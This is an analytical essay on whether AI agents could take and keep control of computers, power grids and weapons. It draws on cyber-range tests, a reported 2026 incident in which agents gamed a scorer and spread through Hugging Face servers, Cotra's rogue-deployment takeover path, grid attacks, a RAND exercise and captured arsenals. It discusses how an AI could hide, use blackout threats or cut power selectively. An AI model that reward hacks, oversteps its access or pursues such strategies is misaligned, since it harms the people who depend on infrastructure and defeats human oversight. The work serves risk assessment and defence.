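AISI also tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range imitates a company's network, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 14 hours. In results AISI published in March 2026, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 9.8 with the same computing budget, and the best single run reached 22. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts.

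A second range simulates an industrial control system and requires seven steps. The best models in the March results completed fewer than two on average. By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed this range as well, in three of ten attempts.

Neither range includes active defenders or penalises an agent for setting off alarms. In a real company, dozens of noisy mistakes would give the security team dozens of chances to notice an intruder. The lack of defenders matters less when a real team would be slow to respond, as it may be at a weekend. The agents spread through Hugging Face over a weekend, and the company later changed its alerts so that a serious one would reach somebody within minutes on any day of the week.

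The industrial range also omits much of what makes a real plant hard to keep control of, such as operators who can work a pump by hand and equipment that may have changed since anyone last updated the drawings. Completing the simulated attack is good evidence that an AI could disrupt some poorly defended plants, but much weaker evidence that it could run one for its own purposes.

### Computers as an unusually easy target

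The agents repeatedly gained access, the first condition, but only to computers connected to a network. They also had some command, because a server will carry out an order from anyone who presents the right credential. A soldier, by contrast, can call headquarters to question a strange order.

Running the servers cost the agents almost nothing. Hugging Face and its suppliers were already paying for electricity, cooling and repairs, and they kept the servers on throughout the attack because they also needed to use them. The agents also knew how to use the machines, since developers had trained them to write and run software. Neither advantage would apply to a captured warship, whose crew would stop working once they realised who was giving the orders.

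The agents did worst at keeping their access. Hugging Face evicted them within days of their first serious access, and OpenAI shut down the model behind most of the attack less than two weeks after that. But the agents had not planned to stay. They were trying to understand a scorer, and had no reason to defend a server once that task was over. We should therefore expect an AI that was trying to keep its access to do better, perhaps by using fewer machines and leaving less evidence for investigators.

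None of the agents is known to have controlled physical equipment such as a generator, a vehicle or a weapon. They weren't looking for any, so this doesn't show that they would have failed if they had tried. State hackers have already cut off electricity by breaking into computer systems, so intrusions can in principle reach physical equipment. But a company that shares datasets keeps much of its business online by design, and its servers are among the easiest valuable targets for an AI to commandeer.

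### What laboratory studies could not show

Before these incidents, most evidence about loss of control came from experiments. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reviews 19 of them, covering eight properties that could help an AI escape control, such as deception and the ability to copy itself. It rates loss of control "weakly plausible". This rating describes the evidence, not the probability of loss of control, and mostly reflects doubts about whether behaviour in artificial tests would carry over to real use. The evidence on self-copying was especially limited, with only two studies, whose results conflicted.

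The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so its rating does not account for the 2026 attacks. Those attacks partly address its main complaint, because Hugging Face was a real company with real defenders. They are still an imperfect guide to how AI behaves in ordinary use, because OpenAI and AISI had both turned off safeguards that customers' versions have, and OpenAI had trained the main research model to be unusually persistent. The review is also mainly about AIs that seek power, while the Hugging Face agents fit better under what researchers call reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Two of the reviewed studies had found reward hacking in experiments, but in the 2026 case Hugging Face had to rebuild servers afterwards.

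### Cotra and Steckler on the distance to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is measuring progress from the cheating publicly known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it passed, not the probability of a takeover. By comparison, the July agents worked together in far larger numbers, pursued more ambitious plans and put more effort into deception. She thinks another jump of this size could motivate agents to try hard to maintain a rogue deployment, meaning a group of AIs running secretly inside the company that made them.

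Cotra expects agents to be capable of establishing a rogue deployment within about six months. The rest of her path to takeover would come later:

1. The hidden agents weaken the systems that are supposed to detect them.
2. They bring newer and more capable models into the group as the company develops them.
3. The company hands over more and more of its work to AI, until the agents control its operations and its future models.
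4. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which lets the agents seize military power.

Steckler quotes the last of these steps and objects that it skips the hardest part. As a company commander, he was responsible for about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones, vehicles and other equipment. He says that even a swarm of agents with total control of the internet and the power grid could have disabled virtually none of it, and that even the drones needed people to launch them.

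Steckler describes today's equipment, while Cotra describes armed forces that already rely on AI, so their main disagreement is about whether armies will make that change. The Hugging Face attack provides almost no evidence on that question, but much better evidence about the start of Cotra's path. In the most relevant part, which is less well known, agents repeatedly gained administrator access to servers at the company developing them. They did not get as far as taking over the company's security systems or its training of future models. That would require going unnoticed for much longer, and these agents crashed a server within about a week.

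Cotra writes that the agents hardly tried to hide from people because they were preoccupied with the automated scorer, and she thinks they could easily have been sneakier. This is plausible for a few agents, but secrecy would have hampered the group as a whole. Its strength came from hundreds of agents quickly sharing discoveries, and an exchange of 70,000 messages is hard to hide from anyone who is looking.

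If Cotra is right about the next six months and Steckler is right that armies change over decades, a rogue deployment would have to stay hidden for years before there were many weapons it could command. Staying hidden that long seems difficult, since the deployment would have to survive every security review and every replacement of the company's computers. But OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents were doing on their message boards, even though the agents had made little effort to hide the boards from people.

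## Power grids: attacks, restoration and a RAND exercise

Hackers working for states have switched off or broken power grid equipment, and the resulting blackouts lasted hours at most. None of these hackers is known to have tried to run a grid. People planned and ran the attacks, so the attacks are evidence about how vulnerable grids are, not how capable AI is. No AI agent of 2026 is known to have reached a grid's physical equipment.

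### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity company saw their cursors move by themselves as someone else opened circuit breakers. Hackers had broken into the networks of three regional power distribution companies. The hackers opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut off power to about 225,000 customers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

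The hackers probably first got in through deceptive emails as early as May 2014, 19 months before the blackout. They had also prepared to slow the recovery. They flooded one company's call centre with calls for three hours, interfered with backup power supplies, wiped computers and ruined the devices that let control rooms operate the breakers remotely.

Engineers restored power within six hours by going to the substations and operating them by hand. More than two months later, the companies still couldn't operate the breakers remotely, but customers had electricity because crews could run the network manually.

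*Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), reports that several people outside the companies operated the breakers. It now attributes the attack to Russian state hackers. The alert relies on interviews with staff because the American investigators could not review the technical evidence. E-ISAC, which shares security information among North American electricity companies, rated the effect on Ukraine's power system as low. Only a small share of the country's customers lost power, and only briefly.

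A second attack, around midnight on 17 December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv. The outage amounted to 200 megawatts, about a fifth of the city's night-time consumption, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN. The head of the national grid company said his staff switched the equipment to manual control, began restoring supply 30 minutes later and finished within an hour and a quarter (Interfax-Ukraine, *Overnight loss of power in parts of Kyiv city, region*, 2016).

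The hackers probably used malware known as CrashOverride or Industroyer, which could send commands to breakers without a person at the controls. E-ISAC's *ICS Defense Use Case No. 6* (2017) accepts the technical analysis of this malware but rates its role in the blackout only "possibly true", because the grid company had not confirmed finding it. Dragos, an industrial security company, later concluded that the attack also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment before a fault can damage it. This attempt failed, but if it had worked, the next fault might have destroyed equipment. Replacing a burnt-out transformer takes much longer than closing a breaker, which a crew can do in minutes.

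*Anatomy of an attack* (2018) calls the direct effects of the malware "rather unimpressive" compared with what it might have done. The more automated attack also cut power for a much shorter time than the attack in which people moved the cursors. People who write malware of this kind must understand the target's equipment in advance. An AI agent might do better because it could try something else when a command failed.

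### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and two plants that produce both electricity and heat. At the farms, they damaged controllers in the substations that connect the farms to the grid. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity, according to the January 2026 *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team.

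Two weeks after the attacks, Euromaidan Press' *Russia nearly shut down Poland’s power grid in December cyberattack, minister confirms* (2026) reported the digital affairs minister's claim that the country had narrowly avoided a blackout. CERT Polska later found that the hackers could have disrupted generation at the wind and solar farms, but that the Polish grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 had stopped. This finding doesn't cover the two heat and power plants, which the minister may also have had in mind.

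The larger plant heats the homes of almost half a million customers. Hackers spent months in its computer network and stole information, then tried to wipe its machines, but security software blocked the attempt. They got further at a smaller plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* describes how the hackers stopped several industrial controllers at around 7:00 and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment shut down.

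The staff began recovery at about 7:30. They reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of the programs that ran them. The intruder stayed in the network until about 10:10, but no customer lost heat or electricity. Unlike the Ukrainian crews, who operated equipment by hand, these operators depended on having good copies of the software, which they did.

The plant first blamed a contractor, because maintenance was under way that day. CERT Polska suspected an attack only because it knew about the others. It then needed more than three months to work out what had happened, partly because resetting the controllers had erased their records.

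Settling who was responsible took even longer. CERT Polska's first report blamed a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), while the security companies ESET and Dragos blamed a different group with moderate confidence, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Record, a news site, reported that the formal attribution to the FSB came in July. CERT Polska has still not attributed the attack on the smaller plant.

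### Volt Typhoon

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies say works for the Chinese state, has spent years getting into American infrastructure without causing a known blackout. In early 2024, US agencies warned that Chinese hackers might be positioning themselves for disruptive attacks, a warning repeated in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. By May 2026, CISA stated as fact that Chinese hackers had placed malware and access points across US infrastructure, according to The Washington Times (2026). US agencies had found the hackers mainly in communications, energy, transport and water networks, in the continental US and on Guam.

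One victim was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. The group spent nearly a year in the network that runs the utility's equipment, collecting operating procedures and the layout of the grid (CSIS's *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*). Dragos reported that the group kept attacking US utilities through 2025 and that investigators may never find some of the breaches (The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities*).

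Volt Typhoon kept its access for so long because it did so little with it that it was hard to notice, and a small utility may have few people looking for intruders. A misaligned AI could wait in the same way, with copies of itself in many utilities' networks at once. But it couldn't test its plan without risking discovery, and untested plans can fail, as the 2016 attack on protective relays did. If the plan worked, the blackout would prompt a search for the intruder.

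### Why a blackout is easier than control

A hacker can cause a blackout just by opening enough breakers, but controlling a grid requires keeping it running. Grids store very little electricity, so power stations must produce almost exactly as much as customers are using from one second to the next. If they produce too little, their generators slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its normal 50 cycles per second in Europe or 60 in North America. Automatic equipment then disconnects some customers to restore the balance. If the frequency keeps falling, power stations disconnect themselves to avoid damage, which makes the shortage worse.

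A captor would therefore have to forecast demand, adjust the power stations and reroute electricity around failures continuously. It would also need people to repair lines after storms, replace worn-out transformers and deliver fuel to some power stations. The utility's staff would keep doing this work as long as they thought they were working for the utility, so a hidden captor would have their help. But it could not change much and stay hidden, because engineers would notice if electricity started going to the wrong places. They could then disconnect the remote controls and operate the substations themselves.

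Engineers can also split a grid into separate islands, each with its own power stations and customers. An island is more fragile than a large grid because it has fewer power stations to fall back on when one fails. Splitting would still help against an intruder, who would have to control each island separately and could lose some while keeping others.

Sabotaging a grid can also deprive attackers of control over it. The hackers in Ukraine ruined the devices that carried commands to the breakers, so they could no longer operate the breakers themselves. In Poland, hackers wrecked the controllers at wind and solar farms, which kept generating power for their owners. Breaking equipment makes sense for hackers who expect to lose their access within hours. An AI that wanted to use the grid would have to leave this equipment working, and the engineers could then use it too.

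The hackers had access in all these attacks and briefly had command in some, but they never needed operation or endurance because they were only disabling things. An army can try to hold a power station by putting soldiers inside, as Russia did at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. An AI would need robots or human recruits to do that.

### When crews could no longer take over

Ukraine recovered quickly because its utilities had staff who could run the substations by hand and equipment that allowed it. Many other utilities may not have both. Dubber and Lazar (2025) write in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that existing infrastructure often lacks manual controls and similar fallbacks, largely because of the cost or because its owners trust their defences.

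The number of crews matters as much as the controls. Suppose hackers switched off 5,000 substations, about 100 times as many as in 2015, and restoring each one took a crew three hours, including the drive. With 500 crews, the work would take 30 hours. If the utilities had automated their substations and kept only 50 crews, it would take 300 hours, or more than 12 days around the clock. These figures are invented, and engineers would restore the most important substations first. But in a slower recovery, crews would also face new problems, because they rely on phone networks and petrol pumps, which need electricity.

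Some newer equipment, such as solar farms and large batteries, can't practically be run by hand because it relies on electronics that adjust its output far faster than a person could. A technician can disconnect it, but restoring it after an attack means reloading trustworthy software, as in the smaller Polish plant. That could fail if the intruder had altered the saved copies months earlier, or if nobody left at the company knew how to check them.

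Automation can therefore erode the manual fallback gradually. A utility might keep its hand controls but lose the people who have practised using them, and may not notice until an emergency. According to the network security company Aviatrix, CISA started a programme called CI Fortify in May 2026 to prepare essential services to cut their outside connections and run independently for long periods. This would help against an AI as well as against China, if utilities rehearse it.

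The fallback would be weakest if utilities handed daily operation of the grid to an AI and laid off their control-room staff. The AI would then know how to run the grid better than anyone trying to take it back. It could keep control of the grid instead of only shutting it down, though the utilities would have given it most of that control.

### An AI's own need for electricity

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists electricity among an AI's "survival dependencies", along with data centres, networks, factories and robots. Data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators, but the generators run only as long as someone delivers fuel. Even a data centre with its own gas turbines needs gas, spare parts and technicians, which would all become scarce in a long national blackout.

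An AI's dependence on grid power gives it a strong reason not to destroy every grid at once before it has its own power supply, but a much weaker reason not to black out one country if it has copies in others. This dependence doesn't protect humans from an AI that doesn't care about surviving, or one that misjudges how far the damage will spread.

Selective cuts would suit an AI better. The attacks on Ukraine were crudely selective, cutting off some areas while the rest of the country kept its electricity. An AI could cut power to an army base or a rival's data centre and leave its own computers running. It would need to know which lines fed which buildings, so the kind of data that Volt Typhoon took from Littleton would be useful. Large cuts would be riskier, because a sudden loss of many customers leaves power stations producing too much, and the disturbance could spread to the lines that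 feed the AI.

Threats could be even more useful because they leave the grid intact. Suppose an AI demanded that a government leave a certain data centre alone, and blacked out a city for an hour to prove that it could. The government could probably refuse if crews could restore power in six hours, as in Ukraine, but if restoration took 12 days, refusing could lead to many deaths. Manual restoration therefore weakens threats even if it doesn't keep intruders out. The demonstration would also warn every utility in the country, and some would cut their outside connections before the AI could use them.

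Humans can cut off the AI's electricity too. This is easy for one data centre in a known place, where a crew can open the breakers by hand. It's much harder if the AI has copies in thousands of buildings or nobody knows where it is running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists shutting down power infrastructure among its most extreme responses, for cases where leaders accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. In a general shutdown, people would lose heating, water and hospitals while some data centres ran on their generators. The government could therefore decide to restore power before those generators ran out of fuel.

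### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has asked officials and analysts to role-play a crisis like this. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 players acted as senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president.

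In the first half of the exercise, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are under way in other countries. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and begun to take control of factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

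The players' advice in the first half depended heavily on whom they suspected:

- If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had launched it, they might want a broad international coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI had launched it, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks before the AI could spread.

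The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so the players badly wanted a quick way to attribute the attack. The scenario gave them the answer after a week, but the Polish case suggests that they would have waited longer in a real attack. CERT Polska took a month to name a group, and security companies disagreed with it. But utilities can start repairs without the attribution that governments need before they retaliate or negotiate. The staff of the smaller Polish plant began restoring it within about half an hour, even though they were wrong about the cause.

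Smith and colleagues report that the players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous machines, but they didn't know which machines those were or whether the government could organise such a shutdown. The government would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad.

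The players also found that the government had too little ability to analyse an unfamiliar AI quickly, since most of the experts work for private companies. Essential services needed backup systems, and players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks needed to coordinate a response. Nobody had a detailed plan for finding compromised systems and turning them off. The players' ideas for striking back at the AI ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics over a wide area and could disable much of the power grid. Some players wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would destroy machines the country needed.

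A role-play like this is good at revealing questions that officials can't answer. Several of the same gaps came up in all four runs, with different players, so they probably don't reflect just one group's concerns. But the exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, or whether an AI could carry it out, because Smith and colleagues wrote the AI's success into the scenario. Players who said that an effective response might be nearly impossible were reacting to how far they had been told the AI had spread.

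The choice of players also matters. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere and 17 were current or former government officials. All of them played national leaders, so nobody played the AI or the engineers at a power company. A version with engineers might go quite differently, because they could tell the leaders which substations still had hand controls and how many crews were available. The leaders would then know how long they had to survive without power.

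### The argument about military AI cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar, who work at the Australian National University, think that a state could create the rogue AI itself. They discuss military AI cyber agents, meaning AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations on their own. They knew of no public evidence that a fully autonomous one had been deployed. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

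1. States already threaten each other's infrastructure, so they will build agents to attack electricity, fuel and water. Some may also want an agent that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys their government.
2. States will be afraid of falling behind and will deploy these agents before they have tested them properly.
3. An agent escapes from its developers or gets out of control during an operation, and spreads copies of itself, or pieces of itself, across the internet.
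4. The surviving copies replace any that defenders remove, so the defenders can never be sure they have finished.

Dubber and Lazar contrast this with a rogue military robot, which would soon run out of fuel and ammunition. They also think the danger could arrive long before superintelligence. When they wrote, they considered the least developed stage of an attack to be the last, in which the agent decides for itself how to carry out its mission. That gap has since narrowed, as agents in 2026 completed simulated attacks on undefended industrial equipment.

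The grid cases are strong evidence for the first step. A state tried to damage infrastructure in the attacks on Ukraine and Poland, and Volt Typhoon appears to be preparing to do the same. People directed all of these operations, so they provide no evidence for the second and third steps.

Some evidence supports the last step. State hackers have stayed hidden in utilities for long periods, and they control many machines. One network used by Chinese hackers infected more than 200,000 devices worldwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026). But such networks are made up of hijacked home and small-office devices, which can relay messages but are far too weak to run a large AI model. Dubber and Lazar accept that splitting a model among distant machines would make it slow and harder to hide, but they expect engineers to solve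 these problems within a few years.

They also answer the objection that autonomous agents would be too fragile to work without supervision. Computer networks follow written rules, so software can interpret them more easily than a robot can interpret a battlefield. In 2017 the malicious programs WannaCry and NotPetya caused over $14 billion in damage, although they could not adapt. But those programs mostly hit ordinary computers, which are much more alike than industrial equipment at different sites. The hacker who attacked the smaller Polish plant failed to connect to some of its motor controls, probably because the hacker's reconnaissance was incomplete.

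AI would change these attacks most by increasing their number. In 2015, people had to operate the breakers at three companies. Copies of an AI could study the differences between hundreds of utilities at once and attack them all on the same night. Crews that could handle 50 substations might be overwhelmed by thousands. No attack so far has come close to this scale, but the possibility is the best reason to take Dubber and Lazar's warning seriously and follow their advice about keeping manual controls.

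The agent's copies would depend on the grids they were attacking, so the claim that software escapes the limits of fuel and maintenance is only partly right. An agent trying to take control would therefore have to limit its attacks, but a weapon designed only to cause damage might not.

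## Crewed weapons: captured arsenals and cybersecurity audits

Most of the world's military force consists of tanks, aircraft, ships and guns that need a crew. An AI that broke into a tank's computers might be able to stop the tank, but to use it in battle, the AI would need people to drive, load, refuel and repair it. Islamic State in Iraq and the Taliban in Afghanistan have captured large stocks of such weapons in recent years. Both groups already had thousands of armed men, and they got much more use out of trucks and rifles than out of aircraft.

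### The American inventory

Steckler gives a rough inventory of what an AI would have to take from the United States. The US military has over 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, in some 80 countries and territories. It operates thousands of combat aircraft, tanks and artillery pieces, hundreds of warships, tens of thousands of tactical vehicles and millions of small arms. Almost all of this equipment is guarded, crewed and offline. Steckler argues that the military would have to replace much of it with systems that are still theoretical before an AI could take control.

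An AI trying to commandeer an army's crewed weapons would need the cooperation of many more people than the crews. A US armoured brigade has 87 Abrams tanks with four crew members each, so fewer than 350 of its more than 4,000 soldiers ride in tanks. Many of the others carry fuel and ammunition, repair engines, scout ahead or treat the wounded. To use the brigade, the AI would need most of its soldiers to keep working. They might do so if they believed that false orders were real, but the AI would have to keep up the deception for as long as the fighting lasted.

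Keeping weapons on many different bases also protects them. An AI that somehow captured everything on one base would still face the forces on hundreds of others, which would know where to attack. But dispersal doesn't stop an AI from disabling many copies of the same weapon at once if they all run the same software.

Steckler claims that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of his company's equipment. That is clearly true of the rifles, which have no computers to break into, but less clearly true of his attack helicopters.

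### What testers did to new weapons

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) summarises tests from 2012 to 2017 in which Defense Department teams tried to hack into weapons still in development.

The teams found weaknesses that could ruin a mission in nearly every weapon they tested, usually with fairly simple tools. A two-person team broke into one system within an hour and fully controlled it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, watched what the operators were seeing, and disrupted the system to see how they would respond. Testers also made one weapon display a message telling its users to insert two quarters to continue.

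The weapons' operators often didn't notice the testers. One test team worked for several weeks without being detected, and another went undetected even though it was deliberately trying to be conspicuous. When testers made one system restart, its operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed. The operators of another weapon needed outside help to get it working again.

The testers therefore disabled some weapons, at least briefly. It is unclear whether they could have directed any. GAO lists targeting a missile and flying an aircraft among the functions that depend on software, but it describes no test in which a team aimed or fired anything. It left out many details so that readers couldn't identify the weapons. It also counts radios and satellites as weapon systems, so "full control" in a particular test might have meant control of a communications network. Even an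 attacker with full control of an Abrams tank's computers could not load its gun, because a crew member does that by hand.

The audit does weaken Steckler's point about the internet. Several officials told GAO that their weapons were more secure than other systems and typically had no direct internet connection. But weapons also receive radio and radar signals and exchange data with other military systems, so an intruder may have more ways in than their owners realise. Guards and fences still help. One weapon kept out remote attackers and was vulnerable only to authorised users and people physically close to it, so an AI would need a human accomplice to attack it.

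The tests probably understated the danger in some respects. One team had only 41 hours with its target, whereas a determined enemy could spend years. The teams also generally didn't test the industrial control systems inside weapons, which on a ship may run the engines. On the other hand, some officials complained that the testers had received more information than an enemy would have. Developers also had time to fix the weaknesses before soldiers received the weapons, though in one case they had corrected only 1 of the 20 weaknesses that an earlier test had found.

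Later audits don't show whether weapons have become more secure. In 2021, GAO found that only one of four services, the Air Force, had service-wide guidance on writing cybersecurity requirements into contracts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) examines staff cuts at the Pentagon office that oversees weapon tests. The office had 173 programmes on its oversight list in 2025. Some of the remaining staff were overseeing types of weapon they had no expertise in, and they warned that faults could reach the troops undocumented. These staffing problems are a reason to trust future test results less, but the audit included no new attempts to break into weapons, so it isn't evidence that the weapons themselves have got worse.

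Attackers have improved since then. If two people with basic tools could take over a system in a day, an AI that can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company might do the same to many weapons at once. An AI could therefore plausibly disable a large part of a modern arsenal for a few days. Getting the arsenal to fight for the AI is a different problem, and the best evidence on it comes from people who captured weapons by ordinary means.

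### Islamic State at Mosul

Islamic State, a jihadist group that already held territory in Syria and western Iraq, captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, probably attacking with no more than about 1,500 fighters. The Iraqi army and police officially had many times that number, but some of their men existed only on the payroll, and most of the rest fled within days.

Iraqi forces fled Mosul in 2014 too quickly to destroy much of their equipment. Haider al-Abadi, who became prime minister later that year, said on state television in 2015 that Iraq had lost 2,300 Humvees in Mosul alone. The Humvee, an American military vehicle that is often armoured, is useful to a captor because anyone who can drive a truck can drive one, and ordinary mechanics can keep it running for a while.

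Islamic State used Humvees to move its fighters and also packed some with explosives, because the armour could keep a suicide driver alive until he reached his target. A US State Department official said the group used about 30 vehicle bombs of various kinds when it took Ramadi in May 2015. Vehicles used as bombs the same day didn't need spare parts, but each attack used up a vehicle and a driver.

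Islamic State replaced some of its losses when it took Ramadi. A Pentagon spokesman estimated that the retreating Iraqi troops had abandoned about half a dozen tanks, a similar number of artillery pieces and around 100 wheeled vehicles. Islamic State had no factory that could build a tank, so further captures were its main source of heavy weapons, and it lost that source when it stopped advancing.

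More complicated machines were less useful to Islamic State. It captured some of Iraq's American-made Abrams tanks but is not known to have kept any in service for long. In October 2014 the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, reported that former Iraqi officers were teaching Islamic State members to fly three jets captured in Syria. Syria's information minister soon claimed that the Syrian air force had destroyed two of the jets, while US Central Command said it knew of no Islamic State flights. The jets had no visible effect on the war.

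Iraq's allies destroyed a good deal of what was left. US aircraft began attacking Islamic State in August 2014, two months after Mosul fell, and one of their first targets was artillery near Erbil. By late 2015, Central Command's count of damaged or destroyed targets included more than 100 tanks and more than 300 Humvees. Pilots can overcount, and some of these vehicles came from other places. Even the full Humvee count is only about an eighth of the number lost at Mosul, so air strikes alone probably didn't eliminate the captured fleet. Breakdowns, ground fighting and suicide attacks would also have reduced it.

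Meanwhile, Iraq could buy replacements. In December 2014 the US State Department approved the sale of 1,000 more armoured Humvees and 175 Abrams tanks. Iraqi forces attacked Mosul in October 2016 and had retaken it by July 2017. Islamic State had held the city for three years despite having so few ways to replace heavy equipment, but it could not reach Iraq's suppliers.

### The Taliban's captured arsenal

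The Taliban captured a much larger arsenal when the Afghan government collapsed in August 2021. According to the *Final Report* (2025) of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the United States had bought Afghan forces 96,000 ground vehicles, 427,300 weapons, 17,400 night-vision devices and at least 162 aircraft. Much of this had worn out or disappeared before the collapse, and the Pentagon valued what remained at about $7.1 billion.

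Ground vehicles accounted for more than half of that, about $4.12 billion according to figures in Task & Purpose. The Blaze, also citing the Pentagon, lists more than 40,000 vehicles in unknown condition, over 300,000 weapons and more than 1.5 million pieces of ammunition. That is about five pieces of ammunition per weapon, while a rifle magazine usually holds 30. The Taliban had their own ammunition after two decades of war, but a captor without any would have run out almost immediately. All these counts are approximate because the United States had no full record of the equipment even before the collapse.

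The Taliban captured some of this arsenal without fighting. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) describes a chain of direct attacks and negotiated surrenders, in which the loss of one district encouraged the next to give up. Taliban propaganda further weakened the soldiers' will to fight. An AI might be good at this kind of persuasion, but the Taliban also had armed men on the spot who made the threats believable and could collect the weapons afterwards.

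Aircraft had been the Afghan government's greatest advantage over the Taliban, but they were failing before anyone captured them. The air force depended on foreign contractors for maintenance, and American planners didn't expect it to manage alone until at least 2030. In May 2021, the United States withdrew the on-site contractors. Within months, 60% of the American-supplied Black Hawk helicopters could no longer fly, according to an article from the US Air Force's Air University. Ata Mohammed Noor, a pro-government warlord, said that most of the planes were back on the ground and out of ammunition (Stars and Stripes, 2022).

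Pentagon records looked much better, listing 131 of the 162 aircraft as usable on 31 July, about two weeks before Kabul fell. Noor may have been exaggerating to explain a defeat, and the Black Hawks were only one part of the fleet. But a helicopter can also be listed as usable when nobody nearby has the parts or bombs for its next flight.

Then many of the crews left with their aircraft. SIGAR reports that 585 members of the air force fled to Uzbekistan in the days before Kabul fell. The aircraft they took included attack planes and several types of helicopter. Amu TV reported that the Taliban's army chief later admitted that nearly four years of negotiation and pressure had failed to get these aircraft back. This problem is smaller for someone who captures a tank or a warehouse. If an AI frightened a pilot without winning him over, he could fly the weapon out of its reach.

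American troops destroyed nearly all the major equipment they had used themselves, according to the Pentagon inspector general's report quoted in *Pentagon Estimates Taliban Took Control of Over $7 Billion*. The Afghan forces' equipment was separate, and most of it was spread around a country that the Americans no longer controlled. At Kabul airport, which they still controlled, the Americans disabled 78 aircraft before leaving them behind, according to The Blaze. Dawn says that more than 160 aircraft stayed behind, but this appears to be the size of the whole fleet before the pilots fled.

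The Taliban nevertheless got a few aircraft flying, so the Americans either missed some or damaged them too lightly. Ware's *Taliban has learned to use some US helicopters, planes left in Afghanistan* was based on SIGAR's findings about this. The Taliban claimed that about 4,300 former members of the Afghan air force, including 33 pilots, had joined them, but US military intelligence could not confirm how many former soldiers and airmen had done so. In June 2022 a resistance group shot down one of the Taliban's Mi-17 helicopters and captured its crew. Losing one crew matters a great deal to an air force with perhaps a few dozen pilots and no easy way to train more.

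Simpler equipment has lasted, and SIGAR concludes that the captured equipment, weapons and facilities have formed the core of the Taliban's security forces. Small arms have also spread abroad. Dawn cites a Washington Post finding that serial numbers on at least 63 weapons seized in Pakistan matched those of weapons the United States had supplied to Afghan forces.

Civilian infrastructure may have survived even better. In late 2024 SIGAR inspected 90 civilian projects the United States had paid to build, such as roads, power lines and hospitals. It found that 78 were in use as intended and 61 showed some sign of maintenance since the Taliban takeover. The Afghans who used and ran them mostly had good reason to carry on whoever governed the country, while soldiers in a defeated army have much less reason to keep doing their jobs.

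Keeping control has still been expensive. The Taliban's security forces number between 380,000 and 450,000 people, according to a United Nations monitoring report (2025), and security took 46% of government spending in the first half of the 2025 financial year. The Taliban have had trouble paying salaries and have cut some of these jobs. They can make these cuts safely because their armed opponents are divided and too weak to seriously threaten the regime.

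Both captors already had experienced fighters. Former officers of Saddam Hussein's army held senior posts in Islamic State, and the Taliban had fought foreign troops for 20 years. An AI might know more than any of them about how a howitzer works, and it could explain each step to a recruit through an earpiece. This would shorten training, but the AI would still have to find recruits and keep them from fleeing under fire.

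### How long a captured stock lasts

Suppose a captor has a stock S, uses c of it each month and receives r new items each month. If c is greater than r, the stock shrinks by c − r every month and lasts for

S / (c − r)

months. If r is at least as large as c, the stock never runs out. The calculation works for missiles, fuel or spare engines, but artillery shells are a good example because armies use so many of them.

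By early 2023 the US Defense Department had committed more than a million 155-millimetre shells to Ukraine. Ukraine's defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, wrote at about that time that his forces were firing around 110,000 a month, a quarter of what Russia fired. American factories were making about 14,000 a month when the war began and around 40,000 by 2025.

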